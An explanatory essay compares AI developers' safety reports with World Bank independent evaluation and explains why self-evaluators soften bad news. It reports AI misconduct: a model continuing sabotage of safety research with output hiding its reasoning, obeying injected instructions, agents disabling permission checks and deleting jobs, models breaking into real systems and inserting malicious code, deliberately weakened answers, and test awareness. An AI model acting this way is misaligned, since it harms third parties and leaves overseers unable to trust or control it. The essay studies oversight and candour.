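# Making AI developers' safety reports candid: lessons from independent evaluation

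## What are AI safety reports and independent evaluation units?

In AI safety reports, developers of large AI models describe what their own models can do, what harm the models might cause and what the company has done about it. Outsiders seldom have enough access to write a rival account. Independent evaluation units are an older response to a similar problem. Development banks and aid agencies spend public money on projects far from the taxpayers who fund them, and the staff who run the projects also report on how they went. Many agencies therefore have a separate office that checks those reports and does not answer to the projects' managers.

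AI safety reports and independent evaluation units are both cases of self-evaluation, in which people write or commission an assessment of their own work. Self-evaluators usually know the work better than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose from a bad assessment.

### The documents an AI developer publishes

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its framework in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic plans to keep running classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, exempt only trusted users from them, pay people who find ways around them, and protect the model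 from theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Frameworks change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its own since September 2023, five of them in 2026. They are also not fully binding. Anthropic's current version separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow those recommendations. Employees still need the text to report a breach of it, and outside researchers compare it with what the company does. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so some of this publishing is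 now a legal duty.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a "model card" or "model report". The developer's staff write it, and its timing depends on the product's release schedule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, is dated 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version ten weeks later.

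Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the public uses a system card as evidence for a company's safety claims, and outside researchers use it to examine the tests. Some developers share further details privately with government AI safety institutes, but everyone else has only the card, if there is one. When Reed and colleagues chose three reports from spring 2025 to compare, some other companies had not published any for their flagship models.

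A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic published its first under the current policy in February 2026 and has committed to publishing a new one every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. While a system card describes a new model, a risk report covers every model the company offers to the public, plus certain models that only its own staff use. It must conclude by judging how large the overall risk is and whether the benefits justify it. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the chapter on misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A list of limitations and an overall assessment follow. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the argument.

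In-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then give final approval, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and decide what the company may deploy based on it. The board and the Trust normally receive the report after those decisions. They must approve it only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public sees a redacted version.

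An external reviewer is an outside organisation that examines a developer's report or models at a later stage. One is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and a good deal of other non-public data. In return, Anthropic held a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from the review before publication. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used that power and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

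### How the World Bank checks its own reports

The United Nations defines evaluation as an assessment "conducted as systematically and impartially as possible" (quoted in Eckhard and Jankauskas, 2019, *The politics of evaluation in international organizations*). The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, tries to meet this standard in two steps. To illustrate them, this section uses a hypothetical loan for rural clinics, intended to help more women give birth with a trained midwife present.

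When the loan closes, Bank staff write a completion report. They belong to an operating unit, the part of an organisation that runs the work being evaluated. They rate their own project on its outcome (whether it met its objectives at reasonable cost), on the Bank's performance in designing and supervising it, and on how well the team monitored results. The report goes to the Bank's Board, and the public can read it.

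The Independent Evaluation Group, the Bank's central evaluation unit, carries out the second step. A central evaluation unit is an office inside an organisation that evaluates other units' work but has no part in running it. The *Guidance Manual for Independent Evaluation Group Validators* (Independent Evaluation Group, 2024) sets out the procedure. A reviewer reads the completion report alongside the loan agreement, the original project plan and the Bank's strategy for the country. The reviewer takes the project's objective from the loan agreement, never from the completion report, so staff who promised more births with a midwife cannot later claim the objective was to build forty clinics. The reviewer also interviews the last team leader, without revealing the draft ratings. A senior evaluator then reads the same documents and challenges the draft.

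The operating side sees the text only after that, and the regional director has ten business days to comment. Comments can change a rating if they offer credible new facts, but should not if they only repeat the completion report. The unit then publishes its review, which gives its own ratings on the same criteria and also rates the quality of the completion report. The unit reviews every completion report, and there were 307 of them in fiscal 2025, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025). The two sets of ratings often differ, and researchers have measured the gap.

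The manual also covers teams that lower a target during a project. The reviewer rates the outcome against both the old target and the new one, then weights each rating by the share of the loan that the Bank paid out before and after the change. If the clinic team halves its target after the Bank has paid out 80 percent of the loan, the original target still carries 80 percent of the weight. A team that spots a problem early can therefore adjust its target with little harm to its rating, but it gains little by waiting until failure is obvious.

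A major limit of this review is that the reviewer works at a desk and does not visit the clinics, interview mothers or gather any new field evidence. The manual calls this exercise validation and states that it is not an independent evaluation of the project. The unit also carries out separate evaluations of projects, countries and whole sectors. It validates reports on the Bank Group's dealings with private companies too, but does not publish those validations because they contain proprietary information.

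The unit can disagree with a regional director because of its reporting line, the person or body an evaluator answers to. According to the *World Bank Group Evaluation Profile* (2016), the unit's head reports directly to the Board of Executive Directors, who represent the Bank's member governments, and a Board committee oversees the unit's work. Management can dispute a rating, but it does not employ the evaluator in the way it employs a project team.

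Another kind of control is commissioning, which means deciding whether an evaluation takes place, setting its questions and managing the evaluators. Eckhard and Jankauskas argue that whoever decides what evaluators examine, or controls their staff and budget, can shape the findings without editing a draft. Informal access to drafts and evaluators provides further ways to influence the findings. In almost two-thirds of the 24 UN organisations they studied, the administration had more potential influence than the member states, though they did not measure whether that influence was used. The World Bank has removed much of this discretion for completion reports by requiring a report on every project and a review of every report.

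The unit's evaluations also include recommendations. The Bank's managers accept or reject each one in a formal written reply called the management response. They then report every year on what they have done, and the unit checks their evidence, most recently in *2025: Independent Evaluation Group Validation of the Management Action Record* (2026).

### Four ways to mislead without a false sentence

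Checking a safety report for false statements is not enough, because true statements can also mislead, for example when the developer chooses the wrong test. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice in a laboratory, and gives the model a quiz on textbook chemistry. The model scores the same as the old one, and the developer reports this accurately. Readers conclude that the new model is no better at helping in a laboratory, although nobody tested that.

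Reed and colleagues found a real case that comes close. In its report on the model o3, OpenAI used a virology test in a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires selecting every correct answer. There o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, so the newer model was better. OpenAI's report could mislead readers even if OpenAI didn't intend it to. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder one only after the report came out.

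A safety report can mislead simply by leaving results out. For example, a developer might test a model for deception in ten settings, find that it lies to its user in three, and describe only the other seven in the system card. Leaving out a comparison can have much the same effect. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

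A safety report can also obscure a result by placing it where few people will look. Suppose the summary on page 2 of a system card gives a refusal rate of 99 percent for dangerous requests, but a table on page 240 shows the rate falling to 70 percent in long conversations. The card includes both figures, but few people will see the second. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on a 319-page system card from June 2026, is by someone who routinely reads these documents closely and still admits to skipping parts. The obvious way to fix omissions is to publish more, but that makes it easier to bury results.

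Finally, a writer can draw a conclusion stronger than the evidence. For example, testers might give a model 50 chances to sabotage a task and see it take none of them. The developer might report this accurately but conclude that the results support letting the model work unsupervised. A model that sabotages one task in 20 would still show no sabotage in 50 independent trials about 8 percent of the time (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077), and a model that does so less often would pass far more often. Developers can guard against this error by stating in advance what result would change their minds. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave concrete conditions of that kind.

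The World Bank's procedure works better against some of the four than others. It is strong against overstated conclusions because the reviewer mainly checks whether the evidence supports the rating, and the rule about loan agreements stops staff from choosing an easier objective afterwards. It is weak against omission. A reviewer who works mainly from the staff's own account may notice a gap and ask the team leader about it, but is unlikely to find a bad survey that the report never mentioned.

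### What counts as a candid report

Candour means stating failures and open doubts as prominently as successes, with enough evidence for a reader to disagree. Anthropic intends its risk reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". That intention is hard to test, but readers can check a report's text against the definition above.

Any reader can check prominence by noting whether the good and bad results appear in the summary or in an appendix, and how much room each gets. Readers can also check the evidence by asking whether the report gives the method, the numbers and a point of comparison, so that someone could work through them and reach the opposite verdict. Only staff or a reviewer with deep access can check completeness, because finding out whether a failure was left out requires comparing the report with the company's internal test records. Secrets make this check harder, but a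 developer with good reason to withhold details about a weapon can still disclose that something is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. Anthropic has promised to disclose the existence of each redaction in its public risk reports.

A developer with good results and few doubts can report low risk candidly. A report can also be candid and still reach the wrong verdict, or hide a bad result and still reach the right one. Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that Anthropic downgraded a conclusion from its February risk report in August 2026. The company had found that its bioweapon classifiers were not running on the contractor chats, a gap that lasted eleven months. If the people who wrote the February report did not know about the gap, they could have disclosed every failure and doubt they knew of and still misjudged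 the risk.

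## How favourable are the reports AI developers write about themselves?

Outsiders can rarely see a developer's internal test records, so most of the evidence on favourable reporting comes from comparing one part of a report with another. A critic compares a reassuring sentence in the summary with the table behind it and asks whether someone who read only the summary would understand the results correctly. By this test, the long reports of 2026 do lean towards the favourable reading, mostly through wording and placement, since a patient reader can often find the unfavourable numbers further in. But developers, Anthropic above all, have also published failures that outsiders could not easily have discovered.

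### A reassuring headline over worse results

In July 2026 the Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, published an analysis of the system card that Anthropic had issued in June for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released the same model under both names, Fable to the general public with extra safeguards and Mythos only to vetted partners. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how much the documents disclose and how much of that an outsider could verify. They did not test the model.

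According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula's summary of its own work, the new model was less safe than its predecessors in three ways: it was about seven times more likely to compromise AI safety research, easier to hijack with hidden instructions, and worse at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but the researchers thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

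Simula also complained that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on in-house test software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public. Another complaint was that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data. Even so, Simula found that Anthropic's card included more information about contamination, and more comparisons with rival models, than the cards from OpenAI and Google.

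Anthropic published the figures behind all three regressions, so anyone can check Simula's main charge. The table compares Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, and with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's newest public Opus model at the time.

| Test in the June 2026 card | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | What the executive summary tells readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues sabotage of safety research that is already under way (lower is better) | 14% | 2% | 1% | Nothing about this test |
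| Obeys hidden instructions while using a browser, with the safeguards then in use (lower is better) | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | Safety as an agent is "broadly comparable" to both older models |
| Responds appropriately throughout a long conversation about self-harm, with no added instructions (higher is better) | 54% | 70% | 61% | There were "some regressions" |

Simula's leading example, the sabotage test, needs a qualification that the institute's summary leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set Mythos 5 to work as a research agent. When the model started from scratch, the testers never saw it sabotage anything. They then gave it the record of a session in which sabotage had already begun, written as though the model itself had begun it. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14 percent of the time. "Seven times more likely" than Mythos Preview is therefore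 correct for a model that has already started sabotaging, but the test does not support the broader claim.

The UK testers still called the increase noteworthy. A model might start misbehaving in real use because it misread what a user wanted, and it would then be harder to stop if it tends to continue what it has started. They also found that when Mythos 5 continued the sabotage, its visible output did not match its private reasoning in 69 percent of the cases where they could compare the two, compared with none for Opus 4.8.

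Anthropic's description of the model becomes less favourable further into its reporting. In the launch announcement, Anthropic describes the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the card's executive summary, it adds that the model is slightly behind Mythos Preview and sometimes takes reckless actions. In a list of key findings on page 100, it reports that the model more readily continues misconduct that someone else has started for it, but that it does not find this "fully novel or actively dangerous". Anthropic gives no figures there, and the 14 percent appears on page 130.

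None of these sentences is false. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is based on a much broader audit, with about 2,900 simulated investigations per model, and one bad result from an outside tester need not overturn it. But Anthropic could have reported the 14 percent in one line of the executive summary, where it did report a record score on an outside benchmark.

That benchmark measures prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it will obey the attacker. Simula has a better case here than in its leading example. Anthropic opens the topic by calling Fable 5 "our most robust generally-available model". It has some grounds for this, since attackers given a hundred tries on the outside benchmark succeeded 4.8 percent of the time against Mythos 5 and 9.6 percent against Opus 4.8. But Anthropic also warns that Claude models have been near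 the ceiling of this benchmark for several releases, and that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

Anthropic therefore ran harder tests in which the attackers adapt. Without extra safeguards, and with both models reasoning before they acted, Mythos 5 resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8 when writing code (0.45 percent of attempts succeeded, against 7.03 percent) and when operating a computer (0.82 percent against 7.14 percent). In a browser, with the safeguards then in use, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. The browser results appear six pages after the claim about the most robust model. Anthropic had by then built new safeguards that stopped every attack in all 129 browser scenarios, and it planned to deploy them. The claim may have become true soon afterwards, but when the card came out, Anthropic's own figures did not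 support it for browser use, unless Fable 5's additional filters made up the difference.

Simula's charge about self-harm is weak. Anthropic reported the regression in the executive summary, although without the number and in a paragraph that opens by calling the model similar to earlier ones. The fall from 70 to 54 percent is also uncertain, since each figure has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. Even so, Anthropic's in-house experts read the conversations and judged the new model slightly weaker overall, and the card describes what went wrong. With the standing instructions Anthropic adds in its own app, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for Opus 4.8. Companies that build their own products on the model have to write comparable instructions themselves.

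Simula also objects to a safeguard that made Fable 5 give deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user, when someone asked for help building a rival frontier model. Anthropic had announced this safeguard in the first version of the card. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records that a massive negative reaction followed, and that within 48 hours Anthropic replaced the measure with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic then noted the change in the card's changelog. Simula's summary does not mention the reversal. The safeguard was covert towards users, but critics could attack it so quickly only because Anthropic had described it in the card.

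Simula's work has the usual limits of a close reading, since the researchers examined one company's card in depth, knew whose card it was, and relied on their own judgement of its tone. They say the pattern extends beyond Anthropic and point to similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who also wrote *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted one such regression in *GPT 5.5*. The model's score on OpenAI's prompt-injection test had fallen from 99.8 percent to 96.3 percent, which means the failure rate rose from 0.2 percent to 3.7 percent. Mowshowitz also complained that OpenAI did not say exactly what it was measuring.

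In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI makes declines easier to see simply by putting an asterisk beside any statistically significant change from the previous model, whether up or down. The score for handling requests about gore fell from 0.867 to 0.703 and has an asterisk, but the score for handling hateful content fell from 0.904 to 0.827 and does not. The statistical test uses only the prompts on which the two models got different results, so a reader who looks only for asterisks can miss a large fall on a small set of prompts.

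The newest Anthropic card has drawn a subtler objection about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts the model's internal states linked such awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, credits the company with measuring this and with admitting that it lowers confidence in the results. But the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or by how much, so readers have little help in deciding how much to discount its other results. In June, Anthropic had at least reported an experiment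 on the question, in which suppressing the model's awareness of tests produced no dramatic change in its behaviour.

### From missing reports to disputed conclusions

Critics in 2025 also complained that developers published some reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. The largest developers have mostly stopped doing this, and Anthropic and OpenAI now publish cards even for models that are not their flagships.

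Other critics looked at the reports that did exist. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported strong scores on tests for dangerous abilities, then concluded that their models were not too dangerous, usually without explaining why such scores were compatible with safety. He also argued that the companies did not try hard enough to draw out what their models could do, and that outsiders lacked the information to tell how far the scores understated the danger.

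Stein-Perlman's piece is one critic's reading of a handful of documents, without a scoring scheme. Reed and colleagues worked more systematically in October 2025, using STREAM, a standard that lists what a report should disclose about tests for chemical and biological risk. None of the three reports they reviewed stated the conditions that would have led to a different verdict, which fits Stein-Perlman's complaint. Their sample was also tiny, and it covered only one kind of risk.

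Developers have since changed how they argue. Anthropic's risk reports now set out the reasoning claim by claim, which answers much of Stein-Perlman's objection, although METR, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion. A step-by-step argument also makes it easier to see when a developer changes its standard. Constantin reported that Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds between the February and August reports. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

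There may be good reasons for the new wording, and Anthropic listed both changes near the front of the report. But "below the threshold" in August does not mean what it meant in February, and a reader who follows only the verdicts would see no change. A World Bank reviewer who found that a project had changed its target would rate the project against both the old target and the new one.

Two indexes compare more companies, though neither was built to measure candour. Stanford's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, scores developers on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, partly, perhaps, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies that disclose little. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The scores measure how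 much a company discloses, so a company could score well by publishing a great deal of flattering material. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, released a new edition of its AI Safety Index in summer 2026. Outside experts grade companies on their safety practices for this index, but a company can have good practices and still oversell them.

### Failures that developers reported themselves

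A disclosure is better evidence of candour when the company could have kept quiet. The best example by that standard is Anthropic's disclosure, in its August 2026 risk report, of an eleven-month gap in its bioweapon classifiers. The gap involved contractors who work for outside firms and chat with the models to help improve them. About 50,000 of these contractors, vetted only by those firms, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models between May 2025 and April 2026.

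*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have caught, so nothing suspicious reached a reviewer. Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 that were not written by authorised testers, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Hardly anyone outside the company could have learned of the gap, but Anthropic reported it anyway and said it was publishing such failures partly to prompt other developers to check their own systems.

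The August report has further examples. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many other jobs. The company's monitoring did not cover any of them, and staff noticed only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but admits that it cannot confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did. It states this doubt plainly, even though the incident makes the company look careless.

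Anthropic also published how much of its internal traffic it monitors. The rate was 0.2 percent for the category in which the summer's cybersecurity incidents occurred. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in the monitoring out of the public version, saying they might end up in search results and future training data.

In August, Anthropic also made its headline rating less favourable, raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", while acknowledging that its own formal arguments probably still supported "very low". A company seeking the most favourable reading would have kept the old rating. The main reason for the change was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and had deliberately given them internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 was responsible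 for 17 of the 19 actions, and the most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into open-source software. Anthropic repeated the higher rating in the opening pages of its September system card and tied it to the recent incidents. The June summary had disclosed nothing comparable about the sabotage test.

The summer's other incidents are weaker evidence of voluntary candour, because other organisations were already speaking publicly. The UK institute published its own account on 4 August, so Anthropic could hardly have stayed silent about that case. On 30 July the company had reported three earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A third party had misconfigured its test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman who had questioned the company,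 the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began looking through its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Within two days of OpenAI admitting a problem, Anthropic was searching its own records for the same thing. The timing does not reflect well on Anthropic's ability to find such problems unprompted, but it does support the company's reason for publishing failures. By the end of August Anthropic had gone further in explaining what went wrong. It would have been easier to blame the misconfigured test environment, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: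 motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (*Fortune*, 2026). Most dated from May or June, so readers often learned of them months later. A more serious delay followed a breach in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026). Publishing a long list of failures is a real step towards candour, but the government had the strongest claim to know about the breach and waited about three months.

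Readers who praise these disclosures tend to do so on the condition that the company is not silently omitting the worst. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's periodic reports had proved his initial scepticism wrong, since the company was revealing alarming things that it did not have to reveal. He thought somewhat better of Anthropic as a result, subject to that condition. A nearly identical reservation appears on ai.rud.is. Neither writer can check whether Anthropic meets the condition. At least one incident was left out of the public text, and Constantin reported that when Claude reviewed the August report, it judged that incident important and thought Anthropic could publish it in some form.

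### No common baseline for tone

Close readings can show that a particular sentence is more favourable than the table beneath it justifies, but they can't measure how favourable the reports are on average, or whether OpenAI's are more favourable than Google's. That requires an independent account of the same results, which none of the studies above has. The World Bank's evaluation unit provides one for the bank's completion reports by issuing separate ratings.

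Researchers could build something similar for system cards. They could give the tables and test descriptions to qualified readers who have not seen the developer's conclusions and ask them to write the executive summary. They could then compare it with the developer's summary, noting which regressions each mentions, in what order and with which adjectives. Repeating this for several developers over several years would also show whether the reports were becoming more candid.

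So far, the only comparisons between developers' accounts and independent ones are accidental. One comes from the sabotage test, where the UK testers and Anthropic described the same result in the same document. The UK testers called the result noteworthy, but also listed reasons to doubt that it would carry over to real use. In its key findings, Anthropic left out the size of the increase and wrote that the behaviour was not actively dangerous.

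For the June card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model wrote a list of possible concerns and a review for publication, which judged the section fair. Anthropic published the review without the list, and commented that the review's tone was perhaps slightly warmer than the list seemed to merit.

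## Why do people soften bad news about their own work?

The figures that developers describe favourably are mostly accurate, so outright lying explains little of the softening. Scholars of government saw the same habit in public agencies decades ago, and their explanations apply even to honest people who have a programme to protect.

### Explanations from the study of government

In *The Self-Evaluating Organization* (1972), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why organisations so rarely check whether their work achieves anything. He imagined one that did, whose members would be loyal to a method of solving problems rather than to any programme. They would keep comparing results with aims, and would change or close programmes that failed, including their own.

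Wildavsky concluded that hardly any organisation could work like this for long. Organisations build jobs, budgets and promises around particular programmes, and staff work hard partly because they believe in them. An evaluator who keeps asking whether the programme should exist unsettles all of this. He wrote that evaluation and organisation are "to some extent contradictory terms". An organisation can have some staff evaluate while others run the programmes, but then the evaluators propose changes and other people have to bear the consequences, which gives those people good reason to resist.

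If Wildavsky is right, evaluators should give softer verdicts the closer they are to the work. Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner built on his argument in *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations*. They compared 1,082 UN reports and found more positive assessments where operating units had commissioned the evaluation.

The psychologist Donald Campbell put more weight on what officials say before a programme starts. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he argued that reformers trap themselves when they present a reform as certain to work, as they usually do, because most reforms achieve less than their backers promised. An official who has staked a career on a reform cannot risk an honest test. Campbell sarcastically advised such "trapped administrators" to launch the reform in the worst place in the worst year, since extreme figures tend to drift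 back towards the average anyway, and to collect testimonials from grateful participants. He told those running a training course to compare the people who finished it with those who dropped out, so that the course would get the credit for the finishers' determination.

An official can do much the same thing in good faith. Connecticut had a record 324 road deaths in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and Ribicoff announced that the state had saved 40 lives, attributing the whole fall to his policy. Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross looked at nine years of figures instead of two. Deaths had often jumped up or down, with three other falls almost as large, so some of the 1956 improvement would probably have come without any crackdown. They still credited the policy with some effect, because deaths in Connecticut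 went on falling faster than in neighbouring states.

Campbell's remedy was for officials to stress how serious the problem is and promise to try policy A for five years, then switch to policy B if A does not work. A bad result would then no longer threaten anyone's job. He also wanted researchers to evaluate policies rather than individual administrators, because he expected threatened administrators to sabotage the measurements.

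A safety framework could do something similar for an AI developer. If the company has already said which safeguards each test result requires, it can report a bad result and still have a plan for the model. This helps less when the company would hate to carry out the plan, for example because it means cancelling a launch it has already announced.

Campbell also described a case in which better records made an organisation look worse. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, he reformed their record-keeping too. Recorded petty thefts shot up, as he had predicted, because the police had been leaving many complaints out of their records. Recorded murders hardly changed. An AI developer that searches its logs carefully will likewise find more incidents to report than one that does not, and a reader who only counts incidents will think it more dangerous.

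The economist Lant Pritchett, who had spent years at the World Bank, argued in *It pays to be ignorant* (2002) that advocates of a programme invest too little in finding out what it does, because they are competing for money and a credible answer may lose them support. His model has three audiences. Core supporters will fund a programme even if its benefit is small. The general public wants a larger benefit, but good publicity can persuade it that the programme provides one. Hard-headed economists also want a large benefit, and believe only rigorous trials.

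Suppose the backers of a rural clinic program privately expect it to raise the share of births with a midwife by 6 percentage points. The public would fund the program if the increase were above 10 points, and a moving film about a pilot clinic has convinced them it is 15. A trial that found 6 would lose the public's support without winning over economists, so the backers spend the money on another film. If they expected 20, a trial would keep the public's support and win over economists too. Backers therefore have the most reason to avoid a rigorous test when they expect a modest benefit, which is probably the usual case.

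The same reasoning can stop rivals from criticising each other. An advocate who exposes a competing programme's poor results invites retaliation, so everyone is safer saying that aid works and the world needs more of it. Easterly (2002), in *The Cartel of Good Intentions*, adds that aid agencies favour work that outsiders can see, so they produce plenty of glossy reports but little evaluation after the event.

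Pritchett's model only partly fits AI developers. It does not explain why Anthropic ran the adaptive browser attacks that made its new AI model look worse than the old one. A developer needs accurate results to fix its product, and its customers may leave if the product fails them. Villagers who use an aid project rarely have that power, because they don't pay for it. Pritchett's model better explains why a developer would leave an unwelcome result out of the summary.

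Pritchett himself came to doubt compulsory trials, which might seem the natural remedy. A writer on an Oxfam blog recalled how vehemently Pritchett criticised the enthusiasm for randomised trials. He saw that enthusiasm as an example of "thin accountability", roughly the kind that relies on numbers alone.

### How often clients press evaluators

In *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) report an anonymous survey that asked a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association whether an important stakeholder had ever pressed them to misrepresent findings. Of the 37 percent who replied, 42 percent said yes, and 70 percent of those had faced such pressure more than once. People who had faced pressure may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the people who didn't reply had faced it, the share in the whole sample would still be almost one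 in six.

The stakeholders usually wanted the results to look more positive than the evaluator thought right. In nearly 40 percent of the episodes, the evaluator believed the stakeholder knew this would misrepresent the results. Many of the other stakeholders may have sincerely thought the draft too harsh. Rules against lying would do little to stop people who do not think they are asking for a lie.

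The evaluators reported that 16 percent of the episodes ended in misrepresentation. Morris and Clark conclude that evaluators handle most incidents reasonably well. They may be right, but these evaluators were reporting on their own integrity, and the figure cannot include criticisms they decided not to write down.

The same pattern appears in Europe. In *Prone to Pressure* (Social Science Space, 2016), Lyn Pleger and Fritz Sager summarise a study in which they and three colleagues compared surveys of evaluators from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, pressure came most often from the person who had hired the evaluator. Some clients asked for kinder wording and others for a misinterpretation of the results. Among evaluators who had been pressured, 70 percent of the Americans, 49 percent of the Germans and 90 percent of the Swiss had experienced it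 in more than one evaluation. These figures come from separate surveys and depend on what each evaluator counts as pressure, so they are poor evidence that Swiss clients are pushier than German ones. The American results are Morris and Clark's, so the comparison adds only three countries to their evidence.

A client who picks a safe question has less need to argue about the answer. *Evaluation under contract* (2014), by staff and students on an undergraduate course at the London School of Economics (the LSE GV314 Group), reports a survey of academics who had worked on British government evaluations. Of the 357 academics emailed, 57 percent replied. Only 31 percent agreed that the government was often prepared to commission research that might highlight shortcomings in its policies, while 49 percent disagreed. One academic described an experiment in which officials would not allow a realistic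 control group, and thought this made the answer "not worth having".

The government did take some risks. Of the 215 published reports the group also coded, about 70 percent covered pilot projects or policies less than three years old, so the work being judged was mostly the ministers' own and not a predecessor's. Of the reports by the government's own researchers, 62 percent were positive, compared with 58 percent of those by private consultants and 52 percent of those by academics. We would expect that order from Wildavsky's argument, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain it.

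Overall, the group found that government sponsors made significant efforts to get politically useful results. The academics said they mostly resisted, but the group warns readers to treat that claim with caution. It uses the term "docility" for researchers giving clients what they want before being asked. A survey about pressure will miss most of these researchers because they never feel pressured.

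*Don't you forget about me* (Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn, 2023) reports that in an earlier Swiss survey, clients were often unaware that evaluators felt pressured to change results. Evaluators seldom told them, probably in part because they usually depend on clients for future contracts and could lose work by complaining.

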